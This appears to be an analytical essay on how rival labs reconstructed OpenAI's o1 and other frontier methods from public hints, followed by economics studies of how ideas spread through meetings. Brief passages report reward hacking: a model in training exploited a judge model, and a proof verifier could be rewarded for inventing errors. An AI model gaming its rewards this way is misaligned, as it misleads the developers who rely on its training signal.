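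The outsiders drew three inferences from a single sentence of OpenAI's announcement. "Reinforcement learning" suggested problems with checkable answers, "chain of thought" suggested that the model did its extra work at answer time in the text it wrote, and "data-efficient" suggested a limited set of problems. They also assumed that the finished product was one language model and that it hadn't learned by copying expert solutions.

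The problem can be stated briefly. Let *x* be a question and *z* a chain of thought that the model might write. The chance of a correct answer is the average over all possible chains, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

P(correct | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(correct | *x*, *z*)

Training should make good chains of thought more likely. There are too many possible chains to list, so a developer has to sample some and learn from them. Rush and Ritter presented four "suspects" for how OpenAI did this.

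In **guess and check**, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the developer trains the model on the attempts that succeeded. Repeating the cycle makes successful reasoning more common. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, 64 attempts have a 96 percent chance of including at least one success. At one success per thousand attempts, the chance falls to about 6 percent, and most of the compute produces nothing to learn from. Rush and Ritter liked the method's simplicity and its record in earlier research, but they considered it inefficient and saw no evidence that it taught a model to plan or correct itself.

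With process rewards, the training signal covers each intermediate step as well as the final answer. One way to score a step is to have the model finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If 8 of 10 continuations reach the right answer from before the step and only 1 of 10 does from after it, the step was probably a mistake. Scoring a 20-step chain with 10 continuations per step takes 200 extra completions, so developers train a second model to predict the scores. This second model can also write its judgement in words, and a developer could merge it with the first so that one model produces both the reasoning and remarks such as "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." Earlier experiments had shown that step-by-step guidance helped, but it wasn't clear that it was enough for planning.

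**Search.** The model proposes several next steps, explores the promising ones and then trains on what it found. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improve in this way. Monte Carlo tree search has to choose between a branch that has done well and one that it has hardly explored, and a common rule gives each branch the score

*w*/*N* + α√(ln *M* / *N*)

where *w* is the branch's number of successes, *N* the number of times the program has tried it, *M* the number of visits to the point where the branches split, and α a setting that controls how adventurous the search is. With α at 1, a branch with 6 successes in 10 tries scores about 1.10, and one with 1 success in 2 tries scores about 1.61. The program explores the second branch, even though its success rate is lower, because it knows so little about it. Search had produced famous results in games, but it's complicated, and keeping many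 unfinished chains open is costly. Rush and Ritter also counted OpenAI's comments and the rumours against it.

**Learning to correct.** The developer takes a failed chain, finds a correction that leads to the right answer, and trains the model on the whole sequence, including the mistake. A related method runs a tree search and writes it out as one continuous text, including the wrong turns and backtracking. The trained model can then do something like search within a single chain. This explanation fitted the samples OpenAI had published, but training could go wrong if the model learned to ignore the planted mistakes, or if they differed from the mistakes it made itself. On the podcast, Brown had described backtracking as something the model developed without that kind of help, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

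The clues didn't show which of the four methods OpenAI had used. All four use checkable answers and can produce a single model, and a developer could combine them. A developer trying to follow OpenAI would still have had to run experiments, even after collecting every public remark.

### How accurate clues led to a wrong guess

Nathan Lambert, then head of post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, had a better background for this than most outsiders. Soon after the release, he published his first explanation, *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, in his newsletter, Interconnects. He inferred that OpenAI had trained the model with process rewards, and that o1 generated several candidates for each step of an answer, rated them and continued with the best.

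He had three reasons for this. OpenAI's chart of accuracy against answer-time compute suggested a setting the company could adjust, such as the number of candidates. In the samples, the model went back over its own steps, whereas ordinary language models tended to stick to an error once they had made it. OpenAI had also published well-known research on process rewards.

The price also seemed to fit. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (word fragments) of output and $15 per million of input, the same input price as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at its launch. Lambert thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, so he concluded that the extra money paid for candidates that users never saw. But the price may also have reflected a higher profit margin, since o1 had no direct competitor at the time.

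Lambert reported a hint to the contrary in Interconnects. In an online question session for developers, an OpenAI representative had described o1 as a "model" and "not a system". Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete. Rush, too, reportedly favoured an explanation involving process rewards.

Lambert mistakenly listed good process reward models among the things that open developers would need to reproduce o1. A team that accepted the list would have started by collecting judgements on individual reasoning steps, which could have been expensive and which the first teams to follow o1 successfully did not need.

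In December 2024 Lambert argued the opposite in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, which explains how OpenAI could have built o1 with plain reinforcement learning, using rewards for correct final answers and no tree search. He still thought language models might check some failed chains and suggest a better next step, and that process rewards might have helped create early examples.

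He also found a way to produce the chart without a dial. Ask the model each question many times, sort the answers by length, and calculate the accuracy for each length. The result is a curve of accuracy against compute, although the model itself decided how much to write. (Easy questions would distort such a curve by producing short, correct answers, so each question needs enough samples at every length.)

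Lambert changed his mind partly because of Rush's lecture and partly because of his own group's work. The group had trained a model, Tülu 3, with rewards for final answers only. When the researchers ran the training much longer than was useful for a general product, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that". From this cheap experiment, Lambert learned that rewarding only final answers could produce such behaviour, which he had not worked out from months of reading OpenAI's statements.

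Lambert accused OpenAI of presenting o1 in a way that made people believe it used search. He pointed to reports about self-play in the earlier Q* project, Brown's role leading work on search, and "smoke and mirrors" more generally.

A reader replied in the comments that OpenAI had plainly said o1 was a model, not a system. The few raw samples OpenAI published also showed one continuous line of reasoning, so the reader had at first believed OpenAI and concluded that o1 did no search at answer time. Lambert's early posts had then persuaded the reader that search was quite possible.

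The reply answers half of the charge well. A single finished model is unlikely to use a separate search program when it answers, but OpenAI could still have used search in training. As the same reader pointed out, it could have searched for good solutions and then trained the model to reproduce them as a single chain. Still, Lambert offered no evidence of intent. OpenAI had a motive to conceal its methods and admitted as much, but it named reinforcement learning in its first public description, and its researchers did so again in October. Ordinary secrecy and outsiders' knowledge of Brown's career explain the confusion well enough.

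When o1's code name, Strawberry, leaked, many people connected it with the popular question of how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry", which language models often got wrong. According to Brown, this was a coincidence. OpenAI staff had also suspected a link when they saw the question spreading online, and worried that someone inside the company had leaked the name.

### What the followers built

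DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 a few hours later, as Labenz noted that week in *Emergency Pod*. Both companies published their methods, so we can compare the outsiders' guesses with what worked.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It received rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the requested format, but not for individual reasoning steps. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training.

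The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If *r* is the reward for one attempt, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs problems of the right difficulty, the kind of detail that a general description of the method can leave out.

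R1-Zero learned to double-check its answers without any examples of double-checking, but it also mixed languages in its output. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, DeepSeek fixed the language mixing in R1 by training the model on a small number of long reasoning examples before the reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, above the 74 percent that OpenAI had announced for o1 in September.

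DeepSeek also reported failing with two methods that were among Rush and Ritter's suspects. The first was process rewards. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. When they used a model as the judge, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which struggled because language has far more possible continuations than chess. Limiting the search left it stuck on mediocre solutions, and the researchers couldn't train a good enough model to guide it. DeepSeek added that these failures didn't prove the methods unworkable.

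The paper doesn't support blaming this wasted effort on misleading hints. Both methods were prominent in published research, including OpenAI's own paper on process rewards and the work on AlphaGo, so a lab that had never heard of Brown would probably have tried them.

Moonshot got a similar result with a related method. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the company's model matched o1 without Monte Carlo tree search, process reward models or value functions, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Moonshot first trained the model on long chains of thought and then used reinforcement learning. A chart from the report, reproduced by the blogger morluto, shows a smaller internal model's answers becoming longer and more accurate during training. This supports Lambert's later view that a model can come to use more compute on an answer without an added mechanism for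 doing so.

Both labs' success shows that rewards for final answers were enough. It doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same method, since several methods can lead to a similar model.

An academic team that documented its attempt to replicate o1 tried two very different methods. In October 2024 the researchers built trees of possible reasoning steps, scored the steps, and turned the paths through each tree into long training texts that included errors and backtracking. This combined three of the four suspected methods. A month later they described a much simpler method called distillation, in which they collected o1's long solutions to difficult problems through OpenAI's paid interface and trained another model on them. Trained on tens of thousands of examples, the new model beat o1-preview on AIME.

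The researchers presented this partly as a warning. Many groups had recently announced that they had matched o1, and some might have copied its outputs without admitting it. OpenAI evidently hadn't prevented such copying by hiding the raw reasoning, although developers who train a model on another model's solutions don't learn the method that produced them.

### The four questions answered

The OpenAI team's podcast came 110 days before the release of R1 and Kimi k1.5, and Brown's interview at Meta came almost two years before it. But when the two labs chose their direction matters more than when they released their models. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, only 49 days after the podcast, so the podcast probably didn't start that project, though it could have influenced the final version. The May lecture was early enough to help, but only for people who attended or knew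 someone who did.

The speed with which DeepSeek and Moonshot followed OpenAI suggests that they already had some idea which methods to try. A team that tested the four candidate methods one at a time, at six weeks each, would need 15 weeks on average to find the right one. R1 came out less than 19 weeks after o1-preview, which would leave under four weeks to build and test a frontier model. DeepSeek and Moonshot must have worked faster than that, tested several methods in parallel, ranked the right one highly from the start, or begun before September.

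The hints were moderately specific. The most useful were that backtracking had emerged from a simple baseline and that a model could do better with its own chains of thought than with human ones. Each gave anyone trying to follow OpenAI a reason to skip an expensive project. But none of the hints included the problems, settings or amount of training needed, and even with all of them, an expert like Lambert could still reach the wrong conclusion.

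Rush and Ritter openly used social media and remarks by OpenAI staff in their reconstruction of o1, but it is doubtful whether such informal disclosure helped DeepSeek or the Kimi Team build their models. DeepSeek's paper credits the o1 series with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought. However, o1 was a released product that DeepSeek's researchers could examine without listening to anyone at OpenAI. The Kimi Team use o1 as the standard to match, which doesn't reveal how they learned to match it.

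Outsiders had many sources besides talks and podcasts. OpenAI's official post indicated the general direction on the day of the release, earlier papers described all four candidate methods, and anyone who paid could see the model's answers. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm in February 2024, three months before Brown's lecture, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It needed confirmation that this kind of training was worth a large investment more than it needed the idea, and OpenAI provided that confirmation officially, in a chart. The talks and podcasts probably helped most with the next decision, whether to try the simple version first, and may have saved an undecided team one or two failed experiments.

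## Other cases from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI named o1's training method in an official post when it released the model, which left little for talks and podcasts to add. A hint should matter more when a lab has published almost nothing about a model's methods, as with OpenAI's earlier GPT-4. The same four questions about timing, specificity, credit and other routes apply.

### GPT-4 and the eight experts

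OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or internal structure. On 20 June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was "an eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion weights in each part. Eight parts of that size would have 1.76 trillion weights in total. Hotz admitted he knew only some rough numbers, and less about how OpenAI had trained the model.

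Two other people supported the claim, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*. Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's AI work for Bing, had hinted at it the day before. Soumith Chintala of Meta, who co-founded the programming tool PyTorch, repeated it later on 20 June. None of the three worked at OpenAI, and they may all have heard it from the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a blog post written after o1's release, the AI researcher Irpan called the claim the broad consensus, based on "leaks and other places".

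In an ordinary language model, every weight helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative versions of some of its parts, called experts, and a small router picks which ones to use for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model of this kind from the French company Mistral. Each layer has eight experts, and its output is

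*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is the input, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is what expert *i* makes of it, and *g*ᵢ is the share the router gives that expert. The router scores all eight, keeps the best two and turns their scores into shares that add up to one. If the best two score 2 and 1, they get 73 and 27 percent, and the other six do no work on that token. Mixtral therefore has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion at a time. It still needs enough memory for all 47 billion.

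Hotz's description was misleading on this point. He said that OpenAI had simply trained the same model eight times and added "some little trick", and that anyone could do the same by spending eight times the money. In Mixtral, the experts are parts of a single network, and the router is essential. Each token uses only two experts, so the model needs far less than eight times the computation of a model with one. A team that took Hotz literally could have built the wrong architecture or decided it couldn't afford to try.

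At least one project built something close to the literal version. Willison (2023), in *airoboros LMoE*, reported on 24 August that airoboros, a free system for adapting language models, now supported a mixture of experts based on LoRA, a low-compute technique that adds a small set of new weights to an existing model. Willison summarized the GPT-4 rumour as several models "each with a different specialty", and called this the first open-source implementation he had seen of that pattern. The release came at most 65 days after the podcast. This is the most direct link between the rumour and a product, but Willison made the connection, and the developers may have had other reasons.

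The idea that each expert has a specialty also turned out to be doubtful. Jiang and colleagues examined which experts Mixtral used and found very similar patterns for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Only mathematics differed slightly. The router's choices seemed to depend more on syntax. For example, it often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert. GPT-4 might behave differently, but Mixtral evidently worked well without experts in recognizable subjects.

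Mixtral came out in December 2023, about six months after the podcast. It matched or beat GPT-3.5 and Meta's much larger Llama 2 70B on most tests, and it had eight experts, like the rumoured GPT-4. Hotz's remarks may have influenced Mixtral, but the timing and the number of experts don't prove it.

But Mistral had a much better source. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, had studied such models at DeepMind 16 months before the podcast. Two of the paper's four joint first authors, Diego de las Casas and Arthur Mensch, later co-wrote the Mixtral paper. Clark and colleagues traced mixtures of experts back to 1991 and cited several large language models that already used them. Jiang and colleagues likened Mixtral's design to one of these, Google's GShard from 2020. Eight was also an unremarkable number of experts, since the DeepMind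 team had tested every power of two from 2 to 512.

The rumour could still have told other developers something they couldn't get from the papers. Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with up to 200 billion weights, and found that adding experts helped at every size they tried. However, it helped less as the models grew. In its simpler form, their formula for the prediction error *L* is

log *L* = *a* log *N* + *b* log *E* + *c* log *N* log *E* + *d*

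where *N* is the number of weights that process any one token and *E* is the number of experts. The constant *b* is negative, because more experts mean less error, but *c* is positive, so the benefit shrinks as *N* grows. Anyone planning a very large model had to ask whether experts would still be worth the trouble. Irpan remembers that people had long seen them as something to use when you had too much compute and no better ideas. If the best model in the world used them with 220 billion weights in each, a lab could worry less about that. Mixtral, with 47 billion weights in total, was well within the range that Clark and colleagues had already tested.

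Outsiders could also infer part of a model's design from the product's speed and price. To write one token, a computer has to read from memory every weight that the model uses. If each weight takes up two bytes, a computer running a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token has to read about 67 terabytes a second to produce 33 tokens a second. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that even eight of Nvidia's H100 processors couldn't serve such a model at that speed. Yet OpenAI was offering GPT-4 at human reading speed, on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* explains that this was possible because the model used only some of its weights at a time. The inference relied on a leak as well as arithmetic, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed that GPT-4 had more than a trillion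 weights.

Hotz's claim came before Mixtral and was unusually specific for a podcast remark, but Mistral's founders and staff probably didn't need it. It may have mattered more to developers without experience of mixture-of-experts models, who had to choose between an established design and one with a mixed reputation.

### A gold medal in mathematics

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced on social media that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. He said the model wrote full proofs under the same time limits as competitors, who get nine hours over two days, and had no tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof, and the total of 35 points out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Willison reproduced the announcement on his blog the same day.

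Wei hinted at the method in his posts. He wrote that the result required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", and that the team had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time, with no narrow method designed for the contest. Noam Brown, also at OpenAI, wrote that new techniques had made models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". Jerry Tworek, another colleague, added that the model had received very little olympiad-specific work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), he also said that the same reinforcement learning system had produced OpenAI's new agent and its entry in a programming contest.

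This hint mattered because the method behind DeepSeek's R1, in which a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, doesn't work for proofs. Many olympiad problems have no final answer to compare, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic. A second model can judge the reasoning instead, but when DeepSeek tried a model as judge while developing R1, the model in training learned to exploit it. DeepSeek might well have given up on the approach after that, but it now knew that a rival had found some way to train a model on tasks without easily checked answers.

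In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown recalled that about two months before the contest he offered a bet to another OpenAI researcher, who thought the model had less than a one-in-three chance of gold. Wei said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and that progress on hard-to-check tasks had persuaded the team to continue. The core team had three members, and the final push took only a couple of months. This might encourage others to try, although the three relied on much larger groups at OpenAI for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the model.

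The interview also revealed that the team had written its proofs in ordinary language, not in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step, and had used several agents working in parallel. Brown said they probably couldn't go into much detail about the exact techniques. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Wei again said little more than that the team had chosen general methods in the hope that they would work outside mathematics.

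Outsiders disagreed about what they had learned. In the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one reader argued that proofs were a poor example of hard-to-verify work, since software can check a proof once someone translates it into a formal language. The reader also thought that simply applying more reinforcement learning to larger models could have produced this result. Another replied that OpenAI only meant that proofs were much harder to check than numerical answers. Readers also studied the proofs, which were oddly terse. One guessed that their style reflected whatever OpenAI used to grade proofs automatically during training, and another that OpenAI had trained the model on formal proofs. The posts didn't rule out any of these guesses, which lead to quite different research projects.

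The result was also less surprising than the gold medal suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the model solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Within days, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also solved five problems in ordinary language, and the contest's coordinators had graded its proofs.

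DeepSeek responded on 27 November, 131 days after Wei's posts, with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains how DeepSeek trained a model that checks its own proofs.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for fatal flaws. Next, the researchers trained a verifier to predict these grades. If the true grade is *s* and the verifier predicts *s*′, its reward is

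1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier can be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof a score of 0 even if it invents the errors it lists. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to judge whether the errors were real, and included that judgement in the verifier's reward. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained just as accurate.

The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward is

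*R* = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

provided it uses the right format. The second part is high only if the model predicts its grade correctly and describes its errors accurately. Suppose that it writes a fatally flawed proof. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it gets nothing, but if it describes the flaws accurately, it gets 0.24. With minor errors, an honest assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection at most 0.50. The model therefore does best by finding its errors, and better still by fixing them before it answers.

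As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Human grading would have been slow, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and used other runs to check the errors it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human graders.

On the hardest problems, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

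OpenAI's posts contained almost none of this. They didn't mention a trained verifier, a check on invented errors or a reward for honest self-assessment, so at most they gave DeepSeek a direction and a reason to persist. Shao and colleagues credit Google DeepMind, rather than OpenAI, with giving them a reason to persist. They call its gold medal an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs, which is almost the same as a proof of possibility. This was partly their own inference, since a model can write good proofs without a verifier.

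Shao and colleagues cite published research for their method. In one paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its solutions by checking them, and other papers tested how well models could grade proofs. One of the grading studies, by Dekoninck and colleagues, dates from June 2025, before the olympiad. DeepSeek had also previously worked on proofs in formal language. Shao and colleagues cite OpenAI's official posts on o1 and GPT-5, but not the remarks by Wei and Brown.

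DeepSeek's researchers may well have read those remarks, as Wei's posts attracted a lot of attention. But even without the posts, they would have learned from Google DeepMind a few days later that a language model could do this. OpenAI's only real addition was the claim that reinforcement learning had worked without easily checked rewards. That claim could have strengthened the case for a learned verifier, but the research on grading proofs already suggested the same approach.

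### Gemini 3 and the value of more pretraining

Hotz described a design, and Wei described a type of training. Oriol Vinyals's November 2025 post about Gemini 3 was less specific. Its main value to a lab trying to catch up was the news that pretraining could still produce a large gain.

Readers of the post drew opposite conclusions about how Google had done it. Kellogg thought Gemini 3 was a much larger model, but the investor Tunguz stated in *Gemini 3 Proves Pretraining Scaling Laws Intact* that it had a trillion weights, just like Gemini 2.5. A lab trying to match Google should build a bigger model if Kellogg was right, but keep the size and improve the data or the training method if Tunguz was. Acting on the wrong reading could waste a very expensive training run.

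Google's Jeff Dean gave a more useful answer soon afterwards, in a question session at the NeurIPS research conference. According to notes by an attendee, gdymind, Dean said that Gemini 3 still used the transformer design and that its progress came from many small ideas, which the team had tested in small experiments and which each contributed perhaps 3, 5 or 8 percent. Dean also doubted that data was running out, because Gemini had used only part of the available video. He said that the team spent a lot of time filtering its data. Filtering can remove text written by weaker models, for instance, which can make a new model worse.

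If the gains multiply, improvements of 3, 5 and 8 percent combine to about 17 percent, and roughly 14 improvements of 5 percent each double performance on whatever measure Google uses. A rival who overhears one of those 5 percent ideas at a party gains only 5 percent, so this kind of progress is hard to leak in conversation. Hiring someone who knows the whole list would help far more. Still, Dean's answer saved rivals from looking for a single secret and suggested that they should invest in many small experiments.

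Followers could also learn a lot from the model itself. Tunguz noted that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks, so Google's large improvement was plain to everyone. Vinyals's post added that some of it came from pretraining, which test scores can't show. That could easily have affected how a rival divided its compute between pretraining and post-training. Proving that it did would require the rival's internal plans from before and after the post, which no lab is likely to publish. The effect on investors is easier to see, because Tunguz presented the post alongside Nvidia's earnings as evidence against the view that progress in pretraining had stalled.

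It is also hard to tell whether remarks from 2026 helped competitors. Amodei discussed scaling and reinforcement learning with Dwarkesh Patel early that year, and the conversation could plausibly have changed a rival's budget. But rivals were already scaling up reinforcement learning, so a company that did so after the interview might have done it anyway. An xAI engineer's podcast appearance in January 2026 is better evidence of how employers react to such talk than of whether it helps competitors.

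### Hints that led nowhere

An older rumour held that GPT-4 had 100 trillion weights, about 57 times as many as Hotz's figures imply. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a writer who had inadvertently helped to spread the rumour describes trying to correct it. He added a disclaimer to his original article, expecting readers to find it, but few did. He then corrected people who repeated the number, without much success.

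A team trying to catch up that believed this figure would have concluded that it could not match GPT-4, or would have planned for far more hardware than it needed. Unlike a wrong hint about which of ten directions works, an exaggerated estimate of the resources required can stop a team from testing anything, so the team may never discover the error.

The rumours about Q*, an OpenAI project that became widely known in November 2023, are a less clear-cut failure. The name led to speculation because Q is a standard symbol in reinforcement learning and A* is a well-known search algorithm. The reports helped persuade outsiders that o1 used search, but the first teams to match o1 turned out not to need search.

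The rumours may have been accurate about what OpenAI was trying in 2023. A lab tests many ideas and drops most of them, so an outsider who hears about a project halfway through can't tell whether it will lead to a product. Leaks about unfinished work are therefore riskier to follow than remarks about a finished model, such as the o1 team's comment that backtracking had emerged from a simple baseline, but they arrive earlier. Q* became public ten months before o1-preview, which would have been a long head start for anyone who guessed correctly that it was about training models to reason and ignored the speculation about search.

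### Which hints leave a record

| Hint | Follower's product | Lag | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 has eight experts (June 2023) | airoboros | At most 65 days | Published designs |
| Same | Mixtral | About 6 months | Earlier papers, including research by Mixtral's own authors |
| Q* (November 2023) | None identified | – | Research on games and search |
| Reinforcement learning works on proofs (July 2025) | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 131 days | Google DeepMind's announcement, papers on grading proofs |
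| Pretraining still brings large gains (November 2025) | None identified | – | Gemini 3's test scores |

The lags are upper limits on how long the followers needed after hearing a hint, and some of the work may have begun before then. The sample is also biased. These cases are well known because the hint was public and the leading lab was famous, and a hint is much easier to study if a successful product came after it. Suppose followers act on 100 hints, 10 of which help. If half of the successes but only one in 30 failures are documented, a reader would find five successes and three failures, and would estimate a success rate of 63 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

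Irpan gave a rare account of missing a good clue. He had read and liked the paper on Hex that Brown later used in his lecture, but he didn't work out what it implied for language models. He joked that this was why he was writing about o1 and not building it. Most researchers who ignore a good clue never mention it, and a company has no reason to tell its investors that it spent months on a bad one.

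Private hints create the opposite bias because they go unrecorded. If a follower's engineer learns at a dinner which of two methods works, the follower saves a few weeks and nobody outside the conversation finds out. Public cases can therefore exaggerate how often hints succeed while missing much of the help that followers get.

Even when a follower explains where its ideas came from, it has reasons to slant the account. A small open-source project gains attention by linking its work to GPT-4. A company that wants a reputation for original research would rather cite a paper than a rival's podcast, and one accused of copying has even more reason to keep quiet about its sources. An employee who heard something from a friend at another lab would expose the friend by saying so.

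## Measured effects of meetings, conferences and social media on the spread of ideas

Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built if the o1 team had not appeared on podcasts. Economists who study inventors and academics have a similar difficulty. They cannot easily tell whether socializing gives people ideas, because people who already have ideas may seek out company. Researchers therefore look for events that changed who met whom for reasons unrelated to the ideas, such as a law that closed bars or a hurricane that stopped a conference. None of their studies concerns secret AI methods.

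### When the saloons closed

In the early twentieth century, many American working men spent much of their free time in saloons. Some saloons served a single trade and had names like Mechanics' Exchange, and workers from different firms met there and discussed their work. Many inventors came from the same trades. In 1910, labourer, machinist and carpenter were among the most common occupations of patent holders.

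In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) used alcohol prohibition to estimate how much those conversations contributed to invention. Before nationwide prohibition began in 1920, a county could decide whether to allow saloons, unless its state banned them everywhere. A state ban closed the saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in counties that were already dry, so Andrews compared patenting in the two groups before and after each ban. The comparison could mislead if a county was turning against alcohol and new ideas at the same time. Andrews therefore kept only counties that had kept the same rule for at least five years and had voted in line with it in the state referendum.

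Across 726 counties, patents fell by about 12 percent in formerly wet counties relative to dry ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 17 percent. The drop was about 14 percent in the first three years and 6 percent in the next three, when it was no longer clearly different from zero. By then people had probably found other places to meet. *Bar Talk* (Andrews 2023), which summarizes a later version of the study, reports a larger drop of 13 to 35 percent and a recovery within five or six years.

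Several checks suggest that the lost conversations mattered more than the lost alcohol. Women rarely went to saloons, and their patenting didn't fall. Patents by people with distinctively Irish or German surnames, whose communities had many saloons, fell by about 9 percent. Patents by people with Scandinavian, Jewish, Greek or Italian surnames, who were less likely to drink in public, fell by a statistically insignificant 1.4 percent. Laws that also banned drinking at home made no clear difference. In states where voters rejected prohibition, wet counties didn't fall behind dry ones.

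Patents with a single inventor fell about as much as patents with several. Losing a place to find partners would not explain the fall in single-inventor patents, so people who invented alone had probably been picking up ideas in saloons.

The two versions of the study give conflicting results on partnerships. In 2021 Andrews found that established inventors in wet counties became less likely to work with their old partners and relatively more likely to work with new ones. In 2023 Andrews found that they kept working with their old partners at similar rates and struggled to find new ones. The drop in patenting is therefore better established than the explanation of how people's networks changed.

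The study also measures how much people in a county invented, which differs from how much one firm learned from another. A conversation that gives both people a new idea raises the county's total without either employer losing its lead.

### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

*The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) used smartphone locations to detect meetings between workers at different Silicon Valley businesses, then examined whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more. The study tracked 425,000 phones, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

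Firms arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, so a simple correlation between meetings and citations would be weak evidence that meetings spread ideas. Atkin and colleagues address this by studying the firms' neighbours. For example, a chip designer might be next door to a dental supplier, and a software company next door to a law firm. The dental supplier and the law firm have little to learn from each other, so if their staff often meet, the likely reason is the layout of the roads and lunch places. The same layout should bring the chip designers and programmers together by chance. If pairs of firms like these also cite each other more than other pairs do, chance meetings are a plausible cause.

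With this method they estimate "substantial returns" to meeting face to face, and their statistical tests suggest that the estimate reflects unplanned meetings. Of these studies, this one examines the contact most like that at San Francisco's parties and cafés, because it covers unplanned meetings between technology firms in the same region. But the estimate is valid only if the neighbours' meetings have no other connection with the citations. If a nearby university attracted everyone in the area and also led the chip and software firms to do similar research, the estimate would be too high. Patents also make the inventions they protect public, so a conversation may only have led someone to read the patent.

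A lab that fears imitation should care more about whether rivals adopt a technology than whether they cite it. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) measured adoption at one of the largest technology co-working hubs in the United States. The hub assigned offices to 251 startups in a way unrelated to what they might learn from each other. A startup was more likely to adopt a web technology if a nearby startup already used it. The effect weakened quickly with distance, and little remained beyond 20 metres.

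The startups could presumably have found these technologies on their own, so their neighbours mainly showed them which ones were worth using, much like a hint about which direction to pursue. But a lab's training method is harder to adopt than a web tool because a listener can't simply install it.

### A cancelled conference and clashing talks

In late August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The scheduled presenters had already written or planned their papers but could not present them there. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) compared the papers from the cancelled meeting with those from earlier years. They used a smaller annual conference to adjust for changes across the field. For example, if the share of papers cited at least once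 fell by seven percentage points at the cancelled meeting and by two at the other conference, the cancellation would account for the remaining five.

One study used a meeting's cancellation to estimate the effect of presenting there. In its dataset of 29,142 papers, presenting at the meeting raised the chance that someone would cite a paper within four years by five percentage points. According to the University of Kent, a companion study of the same cancellation found that conferences raise the likelihood of writing a paper with another participant by about one-sixth.

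The hurricane stopped the dinners and corridor conversations as well as the talks, so de Leon and McQuillin's study can't separate their effects. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) points out other problems. Many of the papers were unfinished, so audience comments could have improved them, and de Leon and McQuillin could track citations for only 27 percent of the presented papers. Most people at the meeting probably also had no other way to see the work then.

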